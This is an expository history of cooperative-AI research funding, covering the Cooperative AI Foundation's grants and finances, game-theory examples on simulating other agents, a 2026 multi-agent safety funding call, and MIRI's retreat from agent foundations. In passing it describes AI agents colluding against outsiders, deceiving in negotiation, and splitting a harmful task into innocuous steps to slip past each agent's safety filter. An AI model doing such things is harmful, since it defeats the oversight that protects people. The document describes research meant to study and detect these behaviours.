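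Allan Dafoe and five co-authors, including Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz, announced the new foundation on 4 May 2021 in *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*, a commentary in *Nature*. They argued for the same kind of research as the 2020 paper that had named the field, but in a journal that many more scientists read.

The charity did not formally exist yet. The Cooperative AI Foundation's first web page described it as "forthcoming" and named five prospective trustees:

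| Prospective trustee | Connection to the subject |
|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | First author of the 2020 paper |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft's chief scientific officer |
| Gillian Hadfield | Scholar of law and economics who studies rules for AI |
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic |
| Ruairi Donnelly | Co-founder of CERR |

Donnelly would give the only funder a representative on the board. Amodei's position was also unusual, because CERR was an investor in his company. None of the five had worked at MIRI. Horvitz and Amodei could make the new field more credible with the companies building AI.

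Amodei had also advised Open Philanthropy on its sceptical 2016 review of MIRI. The evidence doesn't show that he turned one funder away from agent foundations and later helped another to support cooperative AI. Open Philanthropy published the advisors' comments anonymously, so outsiders cannot tell which ones were his. CERR was a different funder acting five years later, and its people probably already had their own reasons for caring about conflict. A small field also draws on the same experts repeatedly. By late 2025 neither Amodei nor Donnelly was on CAIF's board, but Jesse Clifton, who had written CLR's research agenda, was a trustee while working as a grantmaker at Macroscopic Ventures.

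CERR said very little about why it was giving the money. In its statement, it described itself as a supporter of research on how to "improve the quality of life of future generations" and endorsed CAIF's mission in CAIF's own words. It published no assessment of the research and did not explain why it chose to give $15 million. Open Philanthropy had published several thousand words about a grant to MIRI one-thirtieth the size, including reasons not to make it. Outsiders can therefore examine Open Philanthropy's doubts about agent foundations, but they have to guess why CERR chose to create a cooperative AI charity instead of, for example, giving more money to CLR.

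### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has since explained that it chooses between projects by considering the importance, neglectedness and tractability of a research area. Importance is whether the research is likely to help advanced AI systems cooperate for the benefit of everyone, neglectedness is whether someone else would probably do it anyway, and tractability is whether researchers are likely to make progress.

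CAIF points out that academics use "important" differently. A theorem can matter greatly to game theorists without making AI systems more cooperative. When several university groups are racing to solve the same problem, funding one of them changes little because another will soon have the answer. For the same reason, an experiment that DeepMind would pay for itself is a poor use of a grant, even if the experiment is good.

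Agent foundations would do well on neglectedness, which Soares had stressed when he defended MIRI's research in 2016, but would have more trouble meeting CAIF's definition of importance. A theory of programs that read each other's code bears directly on cooperation, but a theory of how to guess the distant digits of π does not, so CAIF has a reason to fund some parts of agent foundations and not others.

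The foundation looks 10 to 20 years ahead or further, and says it also values curiosity and luck in research. Some skills that could help a program cooperate also help with deception and threats, so CAIF aims for "differential progress", meaning faster progress on skills that usually leave everyone better off than on skills equally useful for harming others. Clifton's agenda had raised similar concerns about coercion.

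### A new lab for Vincent Conitzer

CAIF made its first major grant to Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University who worked on game theory and the ethics of AI. In February 2022, Carnegie Mellon University announced in *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall* that he would move to Carnegie Mellon to lead the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). CERR gave the lab $3 million and CAIF gave it $500,000. CERR's 2021 commitments to cooperative AI total $18 million, including CAIF's $500,000.

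Conitzer was already an established professor before the gifts. Duke had promoted him directly from assistant to full professor in 2011, making him its youngest full professor at the time. He had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon under Tuomas Sandholm, who welcomed him back. The gifts may have made the move more attractive, but he had other reasons to return to a leading computer science department. He kept a part-time post at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI.

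In making his own case for the research, he said that independent AI systems did not yet interact very often, but that he expected them to do so much more and to control more decisions. People cannot keep every ethical decision for themselves, because a self-driving car has no time to ask for advice and social media companies have too many posts for people to check.

Neither funder said which posts the money would pay for, but it probably went mostly to doctoral students and other junior researchers, as is usual at a university lab. The Cooperative AI Foundation says its own grant ran from 2021 to 2025. If CERR's gift covered the same five years, the lab had about $700,000 a year. That would support about seven students at roughly $100,000 each per year, including tuition and overheads.

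The two gifts to FOCAL came close to the $3.75 million that Open Philanthropy had given MIRI in 2017, but they were restricted to the lab's work, while MIRI's grant was general support.

### Paying to see what the other player will do

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) proposes a game theory for advanced AI agents, which differ in some ways from the people and companies that game theorists usually study. For example, a lender who has the code of an AI borrower might be able to copy the borrower and watch whether the copy repays the loan, which is impossible when the borrower is a person or a company.

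*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and so predict its move. A simple investment shows how this changes the outcome. Alice can give $100 to Bob, a trading program that will double it. An honest Bob returns $150, so Alice gains $50 and Bob keeps $50. A dishonest Bob keeps all $200 and Alice loses her $100. With Alice's gain or loss given first, the payoffs are:

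| | Bob is honest | Bob steals |
|---|---|---|
| Alice invests | 50, 50 | −100, 200 |
| Alice keeps her money | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Bob earns more by stealing if Alice invests, so she keeps her money and both get nothing.

Now suppose Alice can pay $10 to run Bob's code in advance and see what it will do, including the result of any random choice it makes. She then invests only if Bob will be honest. If Alice always did this, Bob would get $50 for honesty and nothing for dishonesty, so he would always be honest. But Alice would then have no reason to spend the $10, and if she stopped checking, Bob would do better by stealing.

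In the stable result, both choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other unable to gain by changing. Let s be the probability that Alice simulates Bob, and suppose she otherwise invests without checking. Honesty always earns Bob $50. Stealing earns him $200 when Alice doesn't check and nothing when she does, for an average of $200(1 − s). The two choices earn him the same on average when s is 75%.

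If Bob steals with probability q, Alice earns 50(1 − q) − 100q on average by investing without checking. If she checks first, she avoids the loss but pays the fee, so she earns 50(1 − q) − 10. These are equal when 100q = 10, so Bob steals 10% of the time. Alice then makes $35 on average and Bob makes $50, whereas neither made anything without simulation.

If the price of a simulation falls to $1, Bob steals only 1% of the time and Alice's average gain rises to $48.50. She still checks 75% of the time, since that figure depends only on what Bob stands to gain. Simulation doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the original outcome without trust also remains stable. If Bob's program always steals, Alice does best to keep her money without paying to check, and Bob gains nothing by becoming honest if she never invests.

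Kovařík and his colleagues prove more generally that if the only obstacle to cooperation is distrust of the player that can be simulated, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players. But they also prove that in some games simulation leaves both worse off.

Bob's unpredictability, for instance, may be his only protection. Suppose Bob can join a venture that pays each side $20, but anyone who joins must also play a guessing game. Bob secretly picks heads or tails, Alice guesses, and the loser pays the winner $50. Without simulation, Bob picks at random, wins half the time and makes $20 on average. If Alice can simulate Bob for $1 after he joins, she will always guess correctly, and he will lose $30 overall. Bob therefore stays out, and Alice misses out on the $20 she would have made on average. She would be better off if she could prove she couldn't read his code.

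This second case illustrates why CAIF worries about skills that can help or harm. Predicting a program makes trust possible in the investment but exploitation possible in the guessing game. To decide whether research on simulation is safe, a funder has to consider which situations AI systems are likely to face.

### Copies and near-copies

When Alice simulates Bob's code before investing, she acts like the predictor in Newcomb's problem from decision theory. Once Bob has the money, stealing it can't cause Alice to withhold it. A program that considers only the effects of its action will therefore steal, and Alice can see this in advance.

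Conitzer's group studied a related problem in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023). A player has imperfect recall if it forgets something it knew or did earlier. The theory also applies to a program that runs as several copies, because a copy may not be able to tell which one it is or what the others have done.

Suppose a company runs two identical copies of a program, and each must choose left or right without contacting the other. The company earns $1 if both go left, $2 if both go right and nothing if they differ. If both copies currently go left, neither has a reason to change under causal decision theory. Each treats the other's choice as fixed, so moving right would reduce the company's earnings from $1 to nothing. Under evidential decision theory, a copy judges an act by what it indicates about the rest of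 the world. Choosing right is strong evidence that the other copy will also choose right, so the copy expects the company to earn $2.

The best plan in this case is obvious to anyone who designs the program in advance, but in larger games it may be very hard to find. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They also compare the plans that causal and evidential reasoning would accept, using a suitable rule for how confident a copy should be about where it is. A copy that reasons causally can settle on a plan that no small change would improve, even though a very different plan would be better. Such a plan appears to be easier to find than the best one.

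The lab also worked on the brittleness of programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. In *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) give each program a single number measuring how different the two programs are, instead of full access to the other's code. A program can cooperate when the number is low and defect when it is high.

If the number measures behaviour and not text, adding a comment to one program's code leaves the number at zero, and both programs still cooperate. If one program defected more often, the number would rise and the other program would defect as well. In the prisoner's dilemma that Critch used, a program that exploited the other undetected would earn 3, but one that was detected would earn only 1, compared with 2 for cooperating. Oesterheld and his colleagues proved that the number allows the same cooperative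 outcomes as full access to the code. They also showed that ordinary machine learning methods could learn to cooperate in this way. Jakob Foerster, who had led the work on LOLA, was a co-author.

Much of this research would fit the definition of agent foundations, and it appeared at academic AI conferences. Soares had thought MIRI's problems often fit awkwardly in academia, but FOCAL is evidence that some of them could fit in a computer science department, given $3.5 million and someone to present them as problems about games or algorithms. It is weaker evidence about the rest of MIRI's programme, because none of these papers is an attempt to solve logical uncertainty or the problem of how a system can trust the successors it builds.

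## What the Cooperative AI Foundation has funded and who now pays alongside it, 2021–2026

By December 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) had listed twelve grants, the first to Vincent Conitzer's lab. All twelve paid for university research, and most supported a single project for up to three years.

| Recipients | Work | Amount | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon | A lab for the game theory and decision theory of AI agents | $500,000 | Theory |
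| Jakob Foerster and Christian Schroeder de Witt, Oxford | A junior researcher for Foerster's lab | £166,370 | Multi-agent learning |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell, MIT | A contest based on DeepMind's Melting Pot tests | $134,175 | Multi-agent learning |
| Akbir Khan, University College London | Methods in the LOLA family | £10,000 | Multi-agent learning |
| Joseph Halpern, Cornell | A definition of intention | $123,682 | Theory |
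| Wolfram Barfuss, Bonn | When learning programs start to cooperate by themselves | €172,000 | Multi-agent learning |
| Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes, Harvard | Leaders whose commitments lead others to cooperate | $140,000 | Multi-agent learning |
| Ariel Procaccia, Harvard | AI policies that serve several people at once | $233,264 | Theory |
| Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | How people judge helping and hindering | $500,000 | Human studies |
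| Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine, Washington and Berkeley | Negotiation and deception by language models | $450,000 | Language models |
| Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman, Michigan | Measures of how cooperative AI agents are | $347,424 | Language models |
| Max Kleiman-Weiner, Washington | How norms emerge among AI agents | $293,574 | Language models |

The grants total $2,722,119, £176,370 and €172,000. At $1.25 to the pound and $1.10 to the euro, that is about $3.13 million, or 21% of the $15 million that the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), now called Macroscopic Ventures, committed in 2021.

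Language-model projects received the most, about $1.09 million or 35%. Theory received 27%, multi-agent learning 22% and human studies 16%. Some projects were hard to classify. The Michigan project, for example, covers language models and other learning programs. Counting it under multi-agent learning instead would make multi-agent learning the largest group, with $1.03 million.

Conitzer's and Halpern's grants come closest to agent foundations. Halpern is looking for a usable definition of intention, including the shared intention of agents who pursue a goal together. Shared intention depends on what each agent believes the others intend. The two grants total $623,682, a fifth of the listed funding.

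Procaccia's project is also theoretical, but it draws on the study of voting. He wants to choose a single policy for an AI system that affects several people with different preferences. One of his methods multiplies people's scores instead of adding them. Suppose two people score one policy 9 and 1, and a second policy 4 and 4. The first policy wins by 10 to 8 if the scores are added, but the second wins by 16 to 9 if they are multiplied. With multiplication, the second policy would still win, by 32 to 18, if the first person's scores were doubled, so nobody has to decide whether one person's 9 means as much as another's.

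In the Stanford project, volunteers watch simulated agents interact and judge whether one helped or hindered another. Gerstenberg and Sadigh expect these judgements to depend on what difference an agent made and on what its actions reveal about its intentions. A robot that moves a box out of someone's path may get little credit if the person could easily have walked around it.

CAIF describes each project's purpose but does not explain why it chose that project over others. Its general criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability are the best available guide to its choices.

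### One donor and money left over

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a registered charity in England and files audited accounts. The amounts below, in millions of pounds, come from its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) and *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024). The regulator's summary, the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, has the same totals for income and spending.

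| Period | Income | Spending | Grants (part of spending) | Reserves at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2022 | 2.42 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 2.46 |
| 2023 | 1.97 | 2.35 | 1.81 | 2.08 |
| 2024 | 2.37 | 1.73 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

CAIF usually records a grant in full in the year it makes the offer, even if it pays later. In 2023 it recorded £194,277 for Cornell, or about $247,000 at the exchange rate it used for Stanford's $500,000. That is twice the $123,682 on the public list, so the list may include only half of Halpern's grant.

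Almost all of CAIF's income in 2023 and 2024 came from one donor, CERR. In 2023 CERR, then called Polaris Ventures, gave £1,948,409, which was all of CAIF's grant income and 99% of its total income. In 2024 it gave $3.0 million. CAIF therefore recorded no income from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) or the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in 2023, and at most a very small amount in 2024.

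These funders could still have paid for cooperation research elsewhere. For example, SFF gave the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) $1,218,000 in general support in 2021, which may have paid for some.

Polaris's payments in 2023 and 2024 were instalments of a four-year commitment. CAIF put the commitment at £8.95 million in one report and $11.4 million in the next, the same amount at the exchange rate of the time. CAIF does not explain how the commitment relates to the $15 million. Some of the remaining $3.6 million may have come earlier, because the Oxford grant and about a fifth of Conitzer's do not appear in the accounts after June 2022.

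CAIF spent about $2.9 million in 2023, less than half the $6.88 million spent by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the main institute for agent foundations. By then, much of MIRI's work was not agent foundations.

CAIF could have spent more on new research in 2024, when it had planned to commit up to £1.57 million if it received enough good proposals. It funded three of just over 350 applications, for a total of £657,000, and asked two other applicants to revise proposals worth roughly another £170,000. At the end of the year it had £2.72 million in reserve, although it needed only about £150,000 under its policy.

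In 2024, then, CAIF was short of proposals it wanted to fund. The figures do not show whether the field had too few capable researchers, CAIF's standards were too high, or applicants misunderstood what it was looking for. CAIF's response suggests that misunderstanding was part of the problem. For 2025 it wrote more specific guidelines, asked for full proposals only from the strongest applicants, and added a separate track for early-career researchers.

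A committee that includes outside advisors recommends which applications to accept. In 2023 the trustees made the final decision on grants above £200,000, and the staff who ran CAIF decided on smaller ones. By the 2024 report the threshold had dropped to £50,000, and most of the projects on the list were above it.

### From learning programs to language models

CAIF made two grants in 2021, for game theory and for programs that learn from repeated play. The first project on its list to involve language models was Jaques and Levine's, which began in 2023. Projects in Bonn and Washington illustrate the change, since both study how a group maintains something that everyone can use.

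Barfuss, in Bonn, studies public goods games. Suppose four players have $10 each and can put any amount into a common pot. The organiser doubles the money and divides it equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with $20. If one player keeps their $10 and the others contribute everything, that player ends up with $25 and the others with $15 each. Players get back only 50 cents for each dollar they contribute, so each has a reason to contribute nothing.

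Barfuss uses methods from the study of complex systems to find out when large groups of learning programs will cooperate without being designed to. He is particularly interested in how the group and the individual change each other's behaviour.

Kleiman-Weiner, at the University of Washington, received his grant in 2024 to study similar problems with language models. His project is developing environments including the Governance of the Commons Simulation (GovSim), in which agents share a limited resource. He wants to know which norms emerge among self-interested agents and how talking to each other helps them keep those norms.

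The learning programs in a simple public goods game start with no concept of cooperation. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about sharing and cheating, and can propose a rule, promise to follow it and complain when another agent breaks it. Experiments like Kleiman-Weiner's are therefore more relevant to the AI agents people use. But their results may become outdated sooner, because the next model may behave differently, while the arithmetic of a public goods game stays the same.

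CAIF's contests changed in the same way. The 2023 contest used Melting Pot's simulated worlds and received 672 submissions from 117 teams. The 2024 contest used Concordia, a framework in which language models create worlds like those of tabletop role-playing games. That contest received 878 submissions from 197 participants, and only 15 submissions outperformed the best agent the organisers provided for comparison.

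In July 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation described five more grants, totaling about $560,000, and said it had made another four it had not yet published. The seventeen published grants came to roughly $3.7 million, a quarter of the original commitment. New York University received $150,974 for research on agents that adapt quickly to unfamiliar partners in a version of the board game Diplomacy. Harvard received $213,707 to help human negotiators in humanitarian crises.

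The other three grants in this group are closer to the concerns about conflict that had led CLR to study cooperation. CLR received £74,344 for Mia Taylor's research on spite and other goals that depend on what other agents want. She is investigating whether a model trained on more examples of spiteful behaviour is more likely to become spiteful during later reinforcement learning. Macroscopic Ventures funds CLR directly as well as through this grant.

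Sophia Hatz at Uppsala University received 639,830 Swedish kronor to find ways to measure how well AI systems can coerce others. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute received 373,000 kronor to study how interactions between AI agents could affect international security and to inform diplomats about the risks.

### Paying for people early in their careers

CAIF received 150 applications for its first PhD fellowships in late 2024 and judged about 30% of them relevant and of high quality. It chose sixteen people, giving eight its full funding and eight smaller benefits. It recorded £278,142 for the fellowships that year, more than a quarter of all its grants.

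According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026), 240 people applied for the next round and 14 succeeded. The acceptance rate fell from about 11% to 6%. CAIF says applications rose 35%, but a rise from 150 to 240 is 60%, so it may have counted the first round differently. The strongest applicants could receive up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses for up to three years.

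A fellowship for one person can support a subject that would be hard to fund as a large project. Matīss Apinis, a 2026 fellow, studies whether AI systems cooperate safely when neither can affect the other and each must reason about what the other will do. He has developed tests of how language models handle problems like Newcomb's and how they reason when they are unsure where or when they are. Conitzer's lab had studied similar questions mathematically. Apinis's work suggests that cooperative AI researchers can study some agent foundations questions through experiments on existing models.

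Others in the group study collusion, which is cooperation that harms outsiders. Aashiq Muhamed, at Carnegie Mellon, looks inside models for the mechanisms that lead them to collude, because watching their behaviour may not be enough to detect collusion.

CAIF also pays for places on other organisations' training programmes, including MATS, which matches junior researchers with mentors in AI safety, and PIBBSS, which looks for parallels between natural and artificial intelligence. CAIF lists $34,147 for two MATS scholars in 2024–2025, Jinyeop Song and Zora Che. Its 2024 accounts record £54,544 (about $68,000) for MATS, so the listed figure may be for each scholar.

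Kleiman-Weiner mentored Song, who worked on measuring how much power a language-model agent has over its surroundings, and Che, who worked on how accurately models can judge their own and other models' knowledge. On the PIBBSS programme, for which CAIF recorded £14,533, Aron Vallinder studied how norms of cooperation spread through populations of language-model agents. His mentor was Edward Hughes, a co-author of the 2020 paper that named the field. Some of the small grants went to students of researchers whom CAIF already funded or who had helped to found the field.

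### The $10 million call of June 2026

On 11 June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) and several larger organisations invited researchers to apply for a total of up to $10 million. CAIF's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists the other partners as Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Google.org. Applicants could request up to $300,000 for an exploratory project or focused investigation, or between $300,000 and $1 million for a more ambitious project, with funding for one or two years.

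This research studies what happens when many AI agents working for different people or companies interact. Google DeepMind gives its reasons for funding it in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). Most safety tests examine one model at a time, but a large group of agents may behave in ways that nobody could predict from the individual agents. The company thinks no laboratory can solve the problem alone and wants independent researchers to work on it.

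The partners want research in four areas, which Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes in detail. The first is building realistic environments for experiments, such as virtual marketplaces where agents use real tools and remember past dealings. The partners particularly emphasize this area because researchers need such environments to test and compare ideas in the other three.

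The second is the science of agent networks, which includes dangers that appear only in groups. For example, several agents might divide a harmful task into steps innocuous enough to pass each agent's safety filter. The partners also want a formal account of when a group of agents counts as a single agent with goals of its own. A similar question lies behind Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, in which either a company or one of its employees could be the agent. But the partners want definitions that researchers can apply to real systems, and complain that some existing ones would require an impossible number of observations.

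The third area is the infrastructure that lets agents trust each other, including proof of identity, reputations and binding commitments. Familiar solutions may fail because software is easy to copy. The owner of a dishonest agent could shut it down and start a new copy under another name, whereas a human trader can't easily escape a bad reputation. The fourth area is oversight, such as ways to detect collusion, trace a failure to the agents responsible, or slow a network down before a disturbance spreads.

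The partners exclude purely conceptual work and "toy systems", including classical games, unless researchers have a credible way to extend the results to language-model agents in realistic conditions. Much of the theory that helped start the field would not qualify. Andrew Critch's proof about programs that read each other's code and the analysis of simulation games by Conitzer's group would probably both be excluded.

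The partners still welcome these ideas and cite Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld's 2023 paper as background. They also ask for ways to make commitments through smaller programs whose code other agents can check, a practical version of program equilibrium. A researcher could apply to try this with language-model agents, but a proposal to prove another theorem about the prisoner's dilemma would need to show how the theorem applied to such agents.

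The restrictions also exclude some of CAIF's earlier interests. The call does not cover AI that helps people cooperate with each other, so the Harvard project on humanitarian negotiations would be ineligible. It also excludes research on making an individual agent more cooperative if the researcher tests the agent only alone or in a pair. The partners say they left out some subjects because other programmes already cover them, so the exclusions are not necessarily a judgement on the value of the work.

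### What each partner pays

None of the partners has said how much it is contributing. Schmidt Sciences runs the application process, and Google DeepMind describes Google.org as supporting the call. According to the guidelines, one or more of the partners will fund each successful project and may add conditions. Some of the $10 million could be CAIF's money, which came from Macroscopic Ventures, so adding the full amount to the $15 million commitment might count some money twice.

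Schmidt Sciences has published the most about its terms. It lets universities use at most 10% of the total grant for overheads, which are general costs such as buildings and administration. It usually pays for large projects one year at a time and reviews progress before deciding on the next payment, so a research group with a two-year award may have only the first year's money guaranteed. Open Philanthropy's general support gave MIRI much more freedom than these terms allow.

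The call is open to universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world. Companies can take part but cannot lead a project, and independent researchers must find an eligible organisation to receive the money for them. One criterion is whether commercial interests alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Google DeepMind helps fund the call, which gives outsiders access to some company-backed funding, but there is no public figure for the company's share.

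Applications closed in August, and the partners expected to announce the winners in autumn 2026. As of 26 October, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Blog* listed no awards. The $10 million is therefore best treated as the most the partners might spend, not as money researchers have received.

### New leadership and the need for other donors

The board had changed considerably by the time of the call. Dario Amodei resigned in March 2025. In May, Gillian Hadfield replaced Allan Dafoe as chair, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, became a trustee. Ruairi Donnelly, the co-founder of CERR, resigned on 6 June, and Jesse Clifton joined the same day. Clifton was also a grantmaker at Macroscopic Ventures, so the main donor still had a connection to the board. Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind, who had also co-written the 2020 paper, joined that October, eight months before his employer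 became a partner in the joint call.

CAIF had no chief executive in its first five years. After its chief operating officer left in May 2023, a managing director ran it with Lewis Hammond, the research director. Fernández Ashman (2026) announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* on 8 September that Brigit Goebelbecker would become its first chief executive in October. She came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, where she had worked on strategy for two years while the staff grew from dozens to hundreds. Hammond stayed as research director.

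In the advertisement for her job, *Chief Executive Officer*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for someone who can build "a diversified funding base". It also warns that its activities, research priorities and even its understanding of cooperative AI may have to change, because AI agents are becoming part of society much sooner than it had expected.

CAIF is looking for other donors because Macroscopic's four-year commitment, already running in 2023, must end by 2026 unless the two organisations have extended it. Macroscopic expects to increase its own spending and may well give CAIF more, but CAIF gets 99% of its income from Macroscopic, so it is exposed if Macroscopic's priorities or investments change.

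CAIF has also reduced what it offers to students. According to its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, new fellows will get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, but nothing for tuition or living expenses. Fellowships will last one year, and extensions will depend on how much money CAIF allocates to them. CAIF has not given a reason for the change. The change would let it support more people with the same budget, but makes the fellowship less useful to anyone without another source of income. Applications are due on 20 December 2026. CAIF plans to revise its research priorities in 2027.

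## Agent foundations loses its main home and looks for others, 2021–2026

While the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) was making its first grants, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was withdrawing from agent foundations. MIRI began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, around the time it received its largest gifts, and parted ways with its agent foundations team in June 2024. Since then, the clearest public source of money for this research has been the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which has mostly supported individuals and small groups.

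### MIRI turns to policy

In 2021 and 2022, MIRI's leaders looked for a plan that gave them more hope than the engineering programme they had begun in 2017. They continued to support agent foundations and the engineering work, but on a smaller scale. They also debated the risks of AI with other researchers and helped set up a shared office for other safety organisations.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI grew more pessimistic. Late in 2021, he wrote that he could see no way out "through hard work alone". They thought that people would need to understand far more than they did to control AI systems smarter than themselves, and that nobody, including MIRI, was learning fast enough.

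In 2023 they became slightly more hopeful because politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected. This was despite GPT-4, which had impressed some of them more than they expected and made the danger look closer. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* that March, which called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large new training runs, was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive that year, attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader began by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

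MIRI adopted three objectives. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and it wanted to explain the danger to a wide audience. It would also keep funding some research, but it expected policy and communications to take priority.

The leaders expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon, which made slow theoretical work look less useful. In a poll in autumn 2023, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years. The average was 14.6 years, raised by one answer of 52 years. MIRI had made agent foundations its main focus in 2013, so the median forecast left less time for the work than the ten years that had already passed.

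Soares and Yudkowsky also believed that people at their present level of intelligence should not try to align AI smarter than themselves at all. They wanted humanity to first find ways of making people more intelligent, for example by running copies of human brains on computers, and to leave alignment to those smarter people. On this view, a long halt to AI development would help, but today's theorists would probably not be the ones to solve the problem.

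One staff member publicly dissented, agreeing that MIRI could help with policy in the short term but arguing that its advantage over other organisations lay more in research. They suggested that MIRI use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards, and that it offer stronger technical arguments to regulators and AI laboratory leaders. This would have given theorists a part in the new strategy, and regulators' needs would have influenced what they worked on.

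### The team leaves

MIRI's leaders considered keeping the agent foundations team by either changing what it worked on or making it an independent group funded by restricted grants, with MIRI as its fiscal sponsor.

MIRI already had such an arrangement with AI Impacts, a separate research project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists about $1.2 million in grants to AI Impacts between 2021 and 2023, all of which MIRI received on the project's behalf. Sponsoring the theorists would not have required a new kind of arrangement, but MIRI's leaders decided that parting ways made the most sense, and the team left at the end of June 2024.

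A MIRI employee said that the leaders collectively did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. The employee thought it was good that the research existed, and said that MIRI still sponsored some other alignment work and would probably sponsor more. The leaders' limited hope explains why MIRI stopped paying for the research better than it explains why MIRI declined to handle other people's donations to it.

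A reader of the announcement objected that a halt to AI development is valuable only if researchers use the extra time. The reader argued that if MIRI hoped smarter people would eventually solve the problem, it should want to leave them as much earlier work as possible. The argument has some force because MIRI wanted the halt to last until humanity understood AI much better. But it supports alignment research in general, so MIRI could accept it and still believe that other lines of research were more promising.

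Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that AI systems might speed up safety research for a while before they become dangerous, and that theorists should be ready to use that time. The reader never published it and, after talking to the team, concluded that the theorists would be better off in an organisation that could raise its own money and set its own agenda than in one whose leaders had lost hope in their work. A third reader thought that leaving MIRI might also make the theorists easier to support for donors who disagreed with its politics.

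These advantages depended on a new organisation, which did not exist at the time of the split. The reader who had dropped the open letter spent several weeks helping the team find a fiscal sponsor. Most of the team's members seemed likely to get one, but they had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda. Supporters thought the best short-term solution was an umbrella organisation in which each researcher would work independently.

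### Whether MIRI could afford the team

MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and end the year with $16 million in reserve. It planned to spend between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025, and estimated that its reserves would last just over two years, enough to meet its usual target of at least two years.

MIRI has not published the cost of the agent foundations team. If the team cost $1 million a year, enough for perhaps four researchers at $250,000 each including overheads, it would have raised the 2025 budget to between $7.5 million and $8 million. At that rate, $16 million would last 2.0 to 2.1 years, so MIRI could have kept a team of that size and remained close to its target.

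MIRI's finances looked a little tighter when it made the decision. Earlier in 2024 it had expected its reserves to fall below two years' spending by December, but its investments then did well and it spent less than planned. Some of that saving may have come from not having to pay the departed theorists for the second half of the year.

MIRI also planned to increase its 2025 spending by between $0.9 million and $1.4 million, mainly to add communications staff and AI governance researchers. A small theory team might have cost about the same. Limited money may have made it harder to support all the teams, but MIRI chose which ones to expand.

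MIRI's rejection of sponsorship is stronger evidence that money was not decisive, because restricted donations would have covered most of the cost. Another MIRI employee, who was not speaking for the institute, later said that its leaders usually ask whether a project is worth doing before they look for the money, and that allies will fund specific projects if MIRI falls short. An institute that works this way will drop a project its leaders no longer believe in, even if they could raise the money.

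There is little sign that donors pushed MIRI away from theory. In December 2024, MIRI did not know how many of the funders who had backed its alignment research in 2019 would also support its policy work, so keeping the theorists would have been the safer way to please those donors. But MIRI thought the new strategy might be easier to fund, because the argument for it was simpler and AI risk was getting more attention.

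MIRI's next large award from SFF was for the new strategy. SFF recommended only $54,000 for MIRI in its 2024 round, then up to $1,607,000 in 2025. Most or all of the 2025 award was a pledge by Tallinn to match each dollar MIRI raised from other donors by the end of the year. The pledge was larger than any of SFF's grants that year to people working on agent foundations, but it came a year after the team had left, so it cannot have caused the decision.

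### Abram Demski looks for a salary

In August 2024, Abram Demski, who had argued against causal decision theory while at MIRI, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for a little over a month. Discussions about the team's future had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and grant applications and job hunting had taken up more of it since. None of the applications had succeeded yet.

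He therefore asked readers to support him through Patreon, a website for pledging monthly sums to people whose work one likes. He preferred this to regularly justifying his research to grantmakers, though he did not expect it to become his main income. Readers pointed out that his suggested pledges were too low. The highest was $50 a month, and a salary of $120,000 would take 200 supporters at that level. He added a $500 level, which someone promptly chose.

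People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue his existing research, so he planned to keep working on what he calls tiling agents. An agent "tiles" if the successors it builds, or the new versions into which it rewrites itself, keep some important property, such as a safety rule, even if they differ from it in every other way. The main difficulty is that the agent must trust a successor that may be more intelligent than itself. It cannot predict each of the successor's actions, so it has to rely on general principles, such as an understanding of the successor's goals.

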